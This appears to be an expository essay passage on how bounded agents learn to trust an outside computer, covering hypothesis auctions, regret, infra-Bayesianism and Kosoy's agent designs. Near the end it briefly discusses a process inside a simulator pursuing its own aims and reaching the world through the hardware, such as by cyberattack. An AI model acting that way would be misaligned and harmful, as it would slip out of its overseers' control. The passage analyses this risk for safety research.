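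On long tasks, an agent must repeatedly decide what to compute next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) assigns these decisions to a separate controller that directs other model calls, the workers. In each cycle, the controller updates its account of what the work has established, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth the computation given the remaining budget, and sends instructions to the workers. It lists the steps without access to the budget, so that it does not overlook valuable steps that need a lot of computation. The controller's own calls count against the same budget as the workers'.

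On ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents reconstruct whole programs, this system passed 71.5 per cent of the tests with GPT-5.5 and an allowance of 1,200 calls. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, passed 58.0 per cent with the same model. A simpler controller with the same workers and allowance, which chose each action in a single call, passed 63.7 per cent. On three other benchmarks, with 100 calls per problem, the full controller scored on average between 3.6 and 4.2 points higher than the simpler one. The full controller only makes a rough judgement in words, so these gains do not come from calculating the value of computation. The two controllers also differed in how they stored and retrieved earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberating about whether a call is worth making. With small allowances, the extra deliberation could lower the score because it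 used calls that the workers needed.

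## Learning from its record when to rely on the machine

The value of a run depends on how often the machine is right. The agent can't work this out from a model of the machine, so it has to judge the machine by its results. It can treat "buy the result and act on it" as a third option, R, and learn R's average reward by trying it. If every report is correct, R yields 0.95 or 0.55, an average of 0.75. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues describes how an agent should learn from such payoffs. Their paper does not discuss outside computers, but the theory applies to any source of advice.

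### Promises and records

In each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate eₜ of the reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promise hₜ, the reward it predicts for taking that option. It doesn't have to describe how the machine works. For example, a program of a few lines can recommend R and promise 0.74 in every round.

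A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average, so

[(e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

must be at most zero in the limit as the number of rounds T grows. This condition alone permits foolish choices. An agent meets it by taking B every time and estimating 0.

The other condition, coverage, makes the agent consider alternatives. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended option with a promised reward, and the agent rejects the hypothesis in any round where that promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. A test set M for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record on M is the sum over those rounds of rₜ − hₜ, the reward received minus the reward promised, so it falls whenever the reward is smaller than promised. The agent covers the hypothesis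 if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record, checked in the rounds of rejection, falls without limit. So the agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis with a high promised reward only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the rewards keep falling short.

Suppose the agent always takes A and estimates 0.6. A hypothesis that promises 0.74 for R outpromises the agent in every round. If the agent tests R, the hypothesis's record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. To cover the hypothesis, the agent must estimate at least 0.74 in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.74 on average, which it cannot do by always taking A.

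A simpler rule would be to follow whichever policy has earned the most when tried. Oesterheld and colleagues show how this fails when the tests are biased. In their example, the agent chooses from a set of numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the number it picks. One policy always picks the largest. The other picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests "pick the largest" mainly in rounds where every number is below 1/2, the better policy earns less and looks worse. In the same way, an agent that consulted a computer only about its hardest problems could conclude that guessing works better. Comparing each reward with the promise for that round avoids the problem, because promises can vary from round to round.

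### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one around an auction. Each hypothesis has wealth, which starts at zero. In every round, each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the agent's list.

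Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate will therefore always accumulate enough to win again eventually, and the agent will have to test it. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little left to bid its full promise, which means it has lost nearly all the allowance it ever received. Its losses therefore also grow without limit, as coverage requires.

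The auction also limits overestimation. Whenever the agent estimates more than it earns, the winning hypothesis loses the difference, and no hypothesis can lose more than it has. The total overestimation therefore cannot exceed the total allowance. For the allowance above, this limit is about 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.000024 per round, even with infinitely many hypotheses. The agent can keep the work finite by admitting hypotheses to the auction gradually.

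### The running example as an auction

Suppose the agent has three hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 recommends A and promises 0.6, hypothesis 2 recommends R and promises 0.74, and hypothesis 3 recommends taking B unseen and promises 0.9. All three start with nothing, so the first round is a tie, which we give to hypothesis 1. It then wins five more rounds at a bid of 0.6 while the others save their allowances. After six rounds, hypothesis 2 has 0.61 and can outbid it. The table shows the auction from there, for programs that output 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

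| Round | Winner | Bid | Reward | Wealth of R hypothesis afterwards | Wealth of B hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 7 | R | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 8 | R | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 9 | R | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 10 | R | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 11 | R | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| 12 | R | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

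In its six tests, the R hypothesis promised 4.44 in total and the agent received 4.50, so the hypothesis's record is +0.06. A few more 0s in a row could have reduced its wealth below 0.6, and the agent would then have gone back to A for a while. In the long run, the hypothesis gains about 0.01 per round, and its wealth grows large enough to cover such losses.

The B hypothesis makes the highest promise, 0.9, but doesn't yet have enough money to bid that much. If the R hypothesis can pay its full bid throughout, the B hypothesis first has enough to beat 0.74 in round 439. If that round's program outputs 0, the B hypothesis loses everything and needs until about round 340,000 to save the same amount again. If the program outputs 1, the B hypothesis can bid 0.9 in the following round, but the next 0 takes nearly all its money. The A hypothesis always bids 0.6, so the B hypothesis must bid at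 least that much to win, and it loses at least 0.1 on average each time it does. Its allowance over the first million rounds is only 1.6, so it can win at most about 16 of those rounds on average. Its record, measured against its promise of 0.9, falls by 0.4 per test.

The A hypothesis's promises always hold, but the agent seldom follows it once the R hypothesis has the budget to cover its bid. A hypothesis that promised 0.76 for R would fail as the B hypothesis did, but more slowly, while one that promised 0.749 would succeed. With enough hypotheses in the auction, the agent's estimate approaches 0.75.

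The agent can also learn when to rely on the machine. Suppose the reports are correct for programs with an even number of lines but no better than coin flips for the rest. (A false report of 1 leaves the agent with −0.05, so we would have to rescale the payoffs to keep them between 0 and 1.) R then averages 0.75 on the even programs and 0.50 on the odd ones, or 0.625 overall. One hypothesis always recommends R and promises 0.62, just under that overall average. A rival recommends R for even programs, promising 0.74, and A for odd ones, promising 0.6. The rival wins all the even rounds, which leaves the first hypothesis with the odd rounds, where it pays 0.62 and receives an average of 0.50. The first hypothesis soon runs out of money, and the agent then follows the rival and earns close to 0.675 on average.

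### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose that in every round t an efficient program can identify an option certain to yield a reward of at least Lₜ, and can compute Lₜ. Then a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses earns, in the limit, at least the average of the Lₜ. This is because a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of Lₜ never overestimates, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. In the running example, option A guarantees an average of at least 0.6 however bad the machine is. The theorem also protects the agent from anyone who tries to drain its money through a series of bad deals, provided it can always identify a safe option.

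Option R has no such guarantee, because it sometimes pays 0.55. The theorem for this case concerns payoffs that are algorithmically random with means μₜ, so that, as with pseudorandom outputs, the agent cannot pick out rounds in advance that pay more or less than the means on average. If an option has such payoffs and the means are efficiently computable, a BRIA earns at least the average of the μₜ in the limit. If the machine is always right and the outputs look like fair coin flips to the agent, R has a mean of 0.75, and the agent will average at least that. (The programs must again get longer over time, as they had to in the market of Garrabrant and colleagues, or the outputs would not stay unpredictable in the limit.)

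Two further theorems bound the agent's own computing time. If every hypothesis runs in time g(t), up to a constant factor, the auction can run in time g(t)·q(t), where q may grow as slowly as one likes. But no BRIA for that class can run in time g(t) itself, except in trivial cases. If it could, some hypothesis in the class could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was about to turn down, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it. An agent therefore needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it evaluates. With 10⁹ steps per round and a thousand hypotheses, it can give each at most a million steps, far more than the rule "buy the result and act on it" needs.

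Unlike bounded optimality, the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues includes a general method for building the agent, but it requires the agent to behave sensibly only in the limit.

### Options the agent did not take

The auction resembles a well-studied problem, bandits with expert advice. In each of T rounds, N experts each recommend one of K options, and the agent tries to do nearly as well as the best expert. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives an algorithm whose expected regret, or shortfall from the best expert, is at most on the order of √(KT log N), and shows that this is close to the best possible. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives about 4,550 for three options, a thousand experts and a million rounds, or less than 0.005 per round. The BRIA criterion gives no such bound for a finite number of rounds.

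The bandit guarantee depends on assumptions that Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines the problem so that every option has a definite loss in every round, including options the agent didn't take, whose losses it never sees. The best expert is the one with the smallest total loss when these unseen losses are counted. This definition is harmless in the running example, where the program's output is the same whatever the agent does, but it causes trouble when the payoffs depend on the agent's choice.

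The simplest such case is what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the problem from the first section in which the risky option pays only if the agent's program picks the safe one. An agent that takes the safe option gets 1/2, though the risky option nominally offered 1. An agent that takes the risky option gets 0 and could have had 1/2. The regret is 1/2 either way, so regret gives no reason to prefer the agent that earns money to the one that earns nothing. A BRIA learns to take the safe option, because the hypothesis that promises 1/2 for it gets 1/2 in every test, while any hypothesis that promises more for the risky option gets 0.

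No deterministic agent can have low regret here, because an adversary who knows its algorithm can always set the rewards against it. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) explains the general result, which is due to the information theorist Thomas Cover. Bandit algorithms avoid this problem by choosing at random, so that even an adversary who knows the program can't know the choice. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise, but they don't want to make it a requirement of rationality, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the agent's situation. An agent also has to decide whether to randomise, and someone who predicts that decision could punish the agent for it.

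Their stronger objection is that an agent may have to earn less to reduce its regret. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than option 1. An agent certain to take option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent certain to take option 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4. The example will not persuade defenders of causal decision theory, who also defend taking both boxes in the original problem.

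The same difficulty arises in bandit problems. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the player, because it compares the player's reward with what other actions would have earned if the environment had not reacted to them. The paper proposes policy regret, which accounts for the reaction. No bandit algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret goes to zero against every adversary, but some can if the adversary remembers only a limited number of past moves.

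### Where a good record is not enough

The limiting behaviour can take a very long time to appear. With the allowance 1/(n·i²), the tenth hypothesis on the list takes more than 10²⁵ rounds to save the 0.6 it needs to outbid A. If "buy the result and act on it" were tenth instead of second, the agent would in practice never try it. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the theory's requirements and would let the tenth hypothesis bid 0.6 after about 950 rounds, but it raises the bound on overestimation over a million rounds from 0.000024 to about 0.0033 per round. Both agents are BRIAs, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them.

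A long record can also make the agent slow to notice a change. After 100,000 good rounds, the R hypothesis in the three-way auction has a wealth of about 1,000. If the machine then deteriorates and is right only 60 per cent of the time, R averages 0.55, so the hypothesis loses 0.19 a round. At that rate, the agent takes more than 5,000 rounds to return to A.

BRIAs are also myopic by design, because the criterion concerns only the reward in the present round. Suppose the agent could give up 0.1 once to halve the machine's fee permanently, and would recover the 0.1 in four rounds. That option yields only 0.65 in the present round, so any hypothesis that promised more than the 0.75 from R would overestimate its reward. For the same reason, the agent will not take B after a report of 0 just to check the report. It takes B then only if some hypothesis promises a high reward for ignoring the report,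 and such tests become rare if the machine is right.

The problem is more serious when a mistake can be final. Suppose a new option gives a reward of 1 but has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent each time it is chosen. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 will have a perfect record for as long as the agent survives. The agent will therefore follow it, and will have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

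*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general result of this kind about asymptotically optimal agents, a different class of learners that, in any computable environment, eventually do as well as is possible from wherever they have ended up. Such an agent can never stop trying any policy, because however often the policy has failed, there is a computable environment that matches everything seen so far and in which one more try brings the highest reward forever. If each try of some policy has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or in a position from which it could no longer destroy itself (incapacitated, in the paper's terms). The theorem assumes that the agent has no way to get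 near-maximal rewards forever in the real environment. It doesn't apply directly to BRIAs, which are not asymptotically optimal in this sense, but they too must go on testing any hypothesis that keeps outpromising them.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

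Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual regret guarantees don't help with mistakes that can't be undone either, because average regret can go to zero even if the agent makes any number of arbitrarily bad mistakes. They therefore treat each payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. The agent learns only by asking a mentor, and should ask less and less often. In the worst case, an agent that asks rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations, and if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn if there were no risk of catastrophe. For an agent with an outside computer, the similarity condition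 is the more doubtful of the two, because programs that differ in a single character can have unrelated outputs.

Rare cases are a problem even when no single error is fatal. Suppose the machine always fails on one kind of program, and one program in 10,000 is of that kind. After a thousand rounds, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent has not met one. If the exceptional programs become rarer over time, turning up only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the agent could misjudge every one and still be a BRIA, because the errors' effect on the average shrinks to zero.

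Philosophers of science who study computer simulations therefore use other evidence besides the record. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that one may trust a computation nobody can follow in detail if it comes from a reliable process. They list four sources of evidence: a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, tests of the program against its specification and the world, checks that the result survives changes in the assumptions, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the view to algorithms in general, and counts an algorithm as reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time. This definition has the same gap as the BRIA criterion, since an algorithm can meet it and still fail regularly on a rare kind of case. The sources other than the record can cover cases that have not come up yet. For example, an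 engineer who reads the machine's specification might notice that it mishandles very large numbers before any program in the record has used one.

### How language models treat unreliable tools

A learner that trusts a machine too much at first needs the record to correct that trust. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how much trust language models start with. They gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, and replaced the relevant part of each result with false information. When the false result was plausible, the models used it in their final answers 68.0 per cent of the time for search, 40.1 per cent for summaries and 35.5 per cent for code.

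It may be reasonable to use a search result that one can't check, so the more informative figures come from questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. The models still adopted the false result on 56.4, 26.8 and 33.5 per cent of those questions. Four of OpenAI's models solved between 85 and 94 per cent of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet abandoned about half or more of their correct answers when the code tool returned a wrong number. In some cases a model's written reasoning contained doubts about the result and even the correct value, but its answer repeated the wrong one without a warning. Labelling a search source as low-reliability reduced adoption in every model tested, and instructions to verify results helped with all three tools.

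These models had no record to learn from beyond the task at hand, but models can interpret such a record well when they have one. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw a history of their interactions with several other models and had to identify the most reliable one. Most succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and the strongest succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time on GPQA, a set of harder science questions.

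An agent can have an accurate record and still fail to use it well. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) had language models negotiate in groups over repeated games, where one participant could be a covert adversary. After each game, the models assessed the others. In one version, they reported good and bad behaviour, and a Bayesian formula turned the reports into a level of trust. The assessments were accurate, but without guidance on how to use them, the models did not do significantly better than models that made none. The auction avoids this problem because a hypothesis with a bad record cannot pay for a winning bid.

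An agent that stops relying on a tool needs something else to rely on. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that were identical except for the accuracy of the feedback from their tools. Accurate feedback helped a great deal, while persistently misleading feedback made the agents do worse than they did with no feedback. Filtering out suspicious results helped only if the agent had a dependable alternative, which the agent in the running example always has in option A.

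## Agents designed around an outside computer

The auction in the previous section treats the outside computer as one more source of advice, so the agent learns nothing about programs in general. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy, who also developed the theory of optimal estimators, proposed an agent that has beliefs about the outputs of programs as well as about the world, and that decides for itself which programs to run. She called the design Turing reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.)

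The agent consists of a core, which is a fixed learning algorithm, and an envelope, which is a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats the envelope as part of its environment, like options A and B, but starts with more information about it. This includes the fact that a program's output doesn't change, so a program that output 1 yesterday will output 1 today. A designer could also build in simple facts about programs, for instance that if one program runs another and reverses its output, the two must give opposite answers. Kosoy doubts that a designer could build in anything as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs and still have a usable algorithm.

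This design partly solves the problem of the hypothesis that does not fit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer would have to leave the hypothesis that option B's reward is whatever the program outputs out of the agent's class, because the agent can't evaluate it. A Turing reinforcement learner can include this hypothesis because it only needs to name the program. The core can then run the program when knowing the output is worth the computation, and rely on a rough belief about the output when it isn't.

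### Hypotheses that leave gaps

"Option B pays whatever this program outputs" is an incomplete hypothesis, since it describes only part of the world. Bayes' rule requires a probability for every observation, which an incomplete hypothesis doesn't give. Filling in the missing probabilities with guesses can go wrong, as Kosoy explained to Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In her example, an agent sees an endless sequence of bits. The bits at even positions follow a pattern that the agent can learn, but none of its hypotheses describes the bits at odd positions. Wrong guesses about the odd bits can then prevent the agent from learning the pattern in the even ones.

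For instance, suppose the even bits are always 1 and the first ten odd bits are also 1. Hypothesis X assigns a probability of 0.9 to each even bit being 1, which is nearly right, and 0.1 to each odd bit being 1. Hypothesis Y assigns 0.5 to each bit. Each pair of 1s has a probability of 0.09 under X and 0.25 under Y, so after ten pairs the odds in favour of Y have grown by a factor of about 27,000. The agent now believes that the even bits are coin flips. If X and Y had assigned the same probabilities to the odd bits, those probabilities would have cancelled out, but the hypotheses in a large class will usually assign many different ones.

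Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, leaves the gaps open. It represents an incomplete hypothesis by a set of probability distributions, namely all those that agree with the hypothesis on the part it covers. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent evaluates each action by the least favourable distribution in the set. In the notation of Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the value of action a under hypothesis M is

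f(a) = min E_μ[r(a, o)], over all distributions μ in M(a),

where M(a) is the set that M allows for action a, and r(a, o) is the reward when the agent then observes o. The agent takes the action with the highest value. It plans as if an adversary picked the distribution, so its expected reward is at least f(a) if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. An agent that averages over the set has no such guarantee.

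Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but human behaviour fits only a set of distributions, and people may react to what the robot did earlier. The robot can learn the predictable part without modelling the people. Realizability is a much weaker assumption in this theory, because the environment only has to satisfy one of the agent's incomplete hypotheses.

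In the running example, suppose the agent knows only that each program has a probability of at least 0.4 of outputting 1. Option B then guarantees an average of 0.4, and option A gives 0.6. Buying a run and following the report guarantees an average of 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.71, so the agent buys the run. If it knew no lower limit, in the worst case every program would output 0. A run would then guarantee only 0.55, so the agent would take A without buying one. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore buys a run only if it knows something about the programs. Here it must know that the probability of outputting 1 is above 0.125, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation of what a run is worth.

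*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the first working agent of this kind on Newcomb's problem and several small bandit problems. In one of the bandit problems, the first of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew in every round. The agent always chooses the second arm, because it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It does so even if the first arm has given higher rewards for a long time, since the mechanism might lower that arm's probability once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior makes the same choice, but one with a different prior may not.

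Another of their experiments measured how this caution affects regret. One arm gives a reward more often than the other, but in risky worlds it also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not estimate how likely a risky world is. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knew this figure. A Bayesian agent that wrongly believed 99 per cent of worlds to be safe had a median regret of about 610. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Planning for the worst thus helps when an agent's probabilities may be badly wrong, but leads to more regret if the agent has good reason to trust them.

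### Learning in idle time

Kosoy's main example for Turing reinforcement learning shows how an agent can replace observations of the world with computation. The running example illustrates it after a small change. At the start of each round the agent now sees a number x, and option B pays P₁(x), where P₁ is a program the agent has to discover. P₁ is only 200 bits long but takes 10¹⁵ steps. Each run takes the outside computer about a second, but the agent has to choose within a tenth of a second. Another program, P₂, always gives the same output as P₁ and takes only 10⁸ steps, so the agent could run it within its own budget. But P₂ is 20,000 bits long. (Kosoy gives no figures, so these lengths are only illustrative.)

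There are 2²⁰⁰ possible programs of 200 bits. If the outputs look like coin flips, each payoff from option B rules out about half of the remaining wrong programs, so about 200 payoffs are enough to identify P₁. Identifying P₂ in the same way would take about 20,000 payoffs. The agent sees a payoff from B only when it takes B, which earns 0.1 less than A on average while the agent is still guessing. So the agent would lose about 20 learning P₁ and about 2,000 learning P₂.

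Knowing P₁ doesn't help the agent choose, because P₁'s answers arrive too late. But at night, when the agent has no decisions to make, it can run P₁ on any numbers it likes and compare the outputs with those of faster programs. After about 20,000 runs, which take less than six hours, it can identify P₂. The agent now believes that option B's reward is P₁(x), which it learned from the world, and that P₁ and P₂ always agree, which it learned from the computer. It therefore runs P₂ in every round, for an average reward of 0.8 instead of 0.6. It had to gamble on option B only 200 times.

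Kosoy assumes the agent has plenty of computing power in its free time. At the usual fee of 0.05, the 20,000 night runs would cost 1,000, or about half of what the agent saved by not learning P₂ from payoffs. The example also covers only the amount of evidence the agent needs, not the work of finding P₂. No computer could try 2^20,000 candidates one by one, so the agent would need a search method that leads it to P₂. Even then, P₁ and P₂ could differ on some rare number that the agent never tried.

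Kosoy drew a general requirement from this example. The agent should learn to exploit any mathematical hypothesis M together with any hypothesis H about the world, once it has made enough runs given the complexity of M and enough observations given the complexity of H. She thought this could plausibly become a rigorous criterion, but she did not prove that any agent meets it.

### Beliefs about programs and the world together

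Kosoy later renamed the design because the term "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can recover from every mistake. She now writes about metacognitive agents, which learn hypotheses about the outputs of programs and about the physical world.

These hypotheses have to allow for outputs that the agent doesn't know yet. Kosoy therefore starts from the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 have four such assignments. Only one is correct, and the other three describe mathematically impossible worlds, which Kosoy calls counterpossible. She may exclude assignments that break simple consistency rules, but the rules have to be weak enough for a bounded agent to learn efficiently, so they can't single out the correct assignment. A metacognitive hypothesis gives a set of joint probability distributions over assignments and histories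 of the world for each policy the agent might follow.

One such hypothesis might be that programs 7 and 8 have the same output and that option B pays the output of program 8. If running program 7 costs only 0.01, the agent can run it instead and earn 0.79 on average. The agent needs both parts of the hypothesis to see that this is a good plan.

Measuring how well a metacognitive agent learns requires a benchmark for its regret. Kosoy considers two ways of turning the joint hypothesis into an ordinary hypothesis about the world, and rejects both as benchmarks. The figures below are for the original version of the running example, in which half of the programs output 1.

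If one averages over the outputs, the hypothesis implies only that option B pays 1 with probability 1/2. An agent with only this information does best by taking A and earning 0.6. An agent that never used the computer would then have no regret, so the benchmark is too low.

Assuming instead that the agent knows every output gives a benchmark of 0.8. An agent that buys every run earns 0.75 and can never close the gap, because it must pay the fee. The gap is small here only because the fee is small. In general, this standard requires logical omniscience, and Kosoy remarks that it leads back to agents like AIXI.

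Kosoy's own benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the joint hypothesis but has to run programs to find out what they output. In the example, this policy buys every run and earns 0.75. An agent that ignores the computer therefore has a regret of 0.15 per round, and one that uses it well has none. Kosoy says this benchmark can be translated back into ordinary infra-Bayesian terms, but the resulting hypotheses are so peculiar in form that nobody would have thought of them without the joint version.

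### How the core could learn about programs

Kosoy suggests that the core could use methods for learning finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The number of questions these methods need grows only polynomially with the automaton's size, provided the learner can ask two kinds of question. It must be able to ask whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string, and to propose an automaton and receive a counterexample, which is a string on which the proposal is wrong. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind by running a program on the string. Counterexamples are harder to get, because no single run is sure to produce one. But if a plan based on a hypothesis earns less than expected, the agent may be able to trace the shortfall to an output that differs from the hypothesis.

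The envelope could also help with mistakes that the agent can't undo. A BRIA has to keep testing a hypothesis that promises high rewards, even if a test might destroy it. In Kosoy's sketch, the agent has a prior over possible environments and can compute what this prior predicts after any history, so it can try dangerous actions in simulation. If an option has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, 10,000 simulated attempts will show about ten disasters at no risk. The agent might learn from these runs a simple rule for recognising safe actions, then follow it in the real world. A simulation reveals only the dangers that the prior allows for, so Kosoy offers a conditional guarantee that if the agent's beliefs at any point admit a useful rule of this kind, the agent can exploit it.

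Kosoy presented a further idea, recursive metalearning, in a 2023 talk and later wrote it down. It concerns agents that improve their own learning. Suppose the agent in the example with P₁ and P₂ notices that fast versions of slow programs tend to share a structure, so it needs only 500 bits to describe a new one. The next time it looks for a fast version, about 500 runs should be enough instead of 20,000.

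In Kosoy's formal version, each hypothesis comes with a prior over the more detailed hypotheses that could refine it. The agent can also express its beliefs as programs. For each such belief, the agent's hypothesis class must include the hypothesis that the belief is true, and this hypothesis must not be much more complex than the belief itself. An agent that also satisfies a good enough regret bound for the class is recursively metalearning. Such an agent can learn a true hypothesis and then use it to learn other things faster.

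A belief expressed as a program can be about programs, possibly including itself, so its content depends on what those programs output. Kosoy handles this circularity with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees at least one self-consistent interpretation of the belief. Kosoy defines recursive metalearning but does not give an algorithm that achieves it.

Kosoy also suspects that an agent could go on learning about programs forever, in a way that goes beyond memorising more outputs, which it can always do because no program can predict them all. She conjectures that for every true hypothesis about programs, there should be a more detailed true hypothesis that the agent could not get from the first by adding any finite number of observed outputs. She thinks this is very probable but has not proved it.

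### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

Another of Kosoy's designs has three parts, and the agent finishes its learning before it acts. The Simulator is a universal computer that runs thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses which programs the Simulator runs and receives the results. The Controller is connected to the outside world. After a training phase, the Learner writes a program that the Controller runs in real time. In the running example, the Learner might take a month to discover P₂ and then hand it to the Controller, which uses it to choose between A and B.

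The design belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses describe the whole universe and not just the agent's own observations. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent searches its model of the universe for places where its own program is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the program receives there. The agent's goals can depend on which computations run, so running a program may matter to the agent in itself.

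Kosoy's learning criterion for this design assumes that the Simulator's reports are true and that the Controller faithfully runs the program it gets. Because of the first assumption, the criterion applies only to copies of the Learner that really are connected to the Simulator. Without these assumptions, the Learner would have no reason to learn from the results and no way of knowing what its program would do in the world. Both assumptions are strong ones for an agent that rents its computer from someone else.

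The criterion also leaves out the side effects of running programs during training. A real computer uses electricity and gives off heat, and people may react to what it displays. If a program simulates a mind in enough detail, the simulated experiences might be good or bad in their own right. Kosoy excludes both kinds of effect because an agent that considered them usually couldn't experiment freely enough to learn. For a similar reason, the criterion evaluates each moment of training separately, so the Learner doesn't have to consider whether running a program now might spoil later runs.

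The Learner may need to choose its experiments at random. If its choices were predictable, it could not rule out the hypothesis that programs behave normally only when it checks them.

Kosoy notes that ignoring side effects is risky because some process inside the Simulator might start to pursue its own aims and affect the world through the hardware, by a route the agent's plans do not consider. She thinks this is unlikely during training, because nothing inside the system receives outside observations from which it could learn to mount a cyberattack. Once the Controller is running, the main danger comes from what its program does, and the criterion accounts for that. She adds that the agent might be able to modify itself to become safer, and that designers could deliberately give it the means, though this would probably require a carefully chosen prior.

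The argument about training is weaker than it may look. The Simulator simulates plans in the physical world, using the agent's prior about that world. If the prior is detailed enough to make the plans useful, the simulations may contain a lot of information about computers and the people who operate them, even without any observations.

### The dispute with Demski

Turing reinforcement learning arose from a discussion with Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and co-developed the BRIA theory. Demski had argued that a good theory of agents should describe how they reason about logic. An agent that learns only from experience has to get things wrong before it gets them right, but if it can also learn from logic, it in effect gets many attempts before its first real one. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games before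 playing any.

Kosoy replied that she prefers to ask what an agent should achieve, usually in the form of a regret bound, and leave its internal workings open. It is easy to show that better predictions lead to better decisions, but she saw no comparable argument for logic. She also pointed out that the chess player must have learned the rules from experience. In her view, an agent that can run programs gets the benefit Demski described without proving theorems, as the agent in the example does when it finds P₂ overnight. Demski agreed that the design captures part of the idea. He meant that agents should learn ways of reasoning from programs they can run and then apply them to programs they can't, not that they must use formal proofs.

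The two are close on this last point, but they disagree more about what a theory is for. Demski wants to understand things that people evidently do, such as judging how likely a conjecture is to be true. Logical induction helped him with that even though it is far too slow to use. Kosoy credits it with moving her towards incomplete hypotheses, but doesn't think logic was the important part.

A later exchange concerned radical probabilism, the view that a rational agent can change its beliefs without learning any particular new fact. For example, someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion, yet be unable to name any evidence for it. Demski asked how infra-Bayesianism, which has a fixed rule for updating on observations, could allow for such changes.

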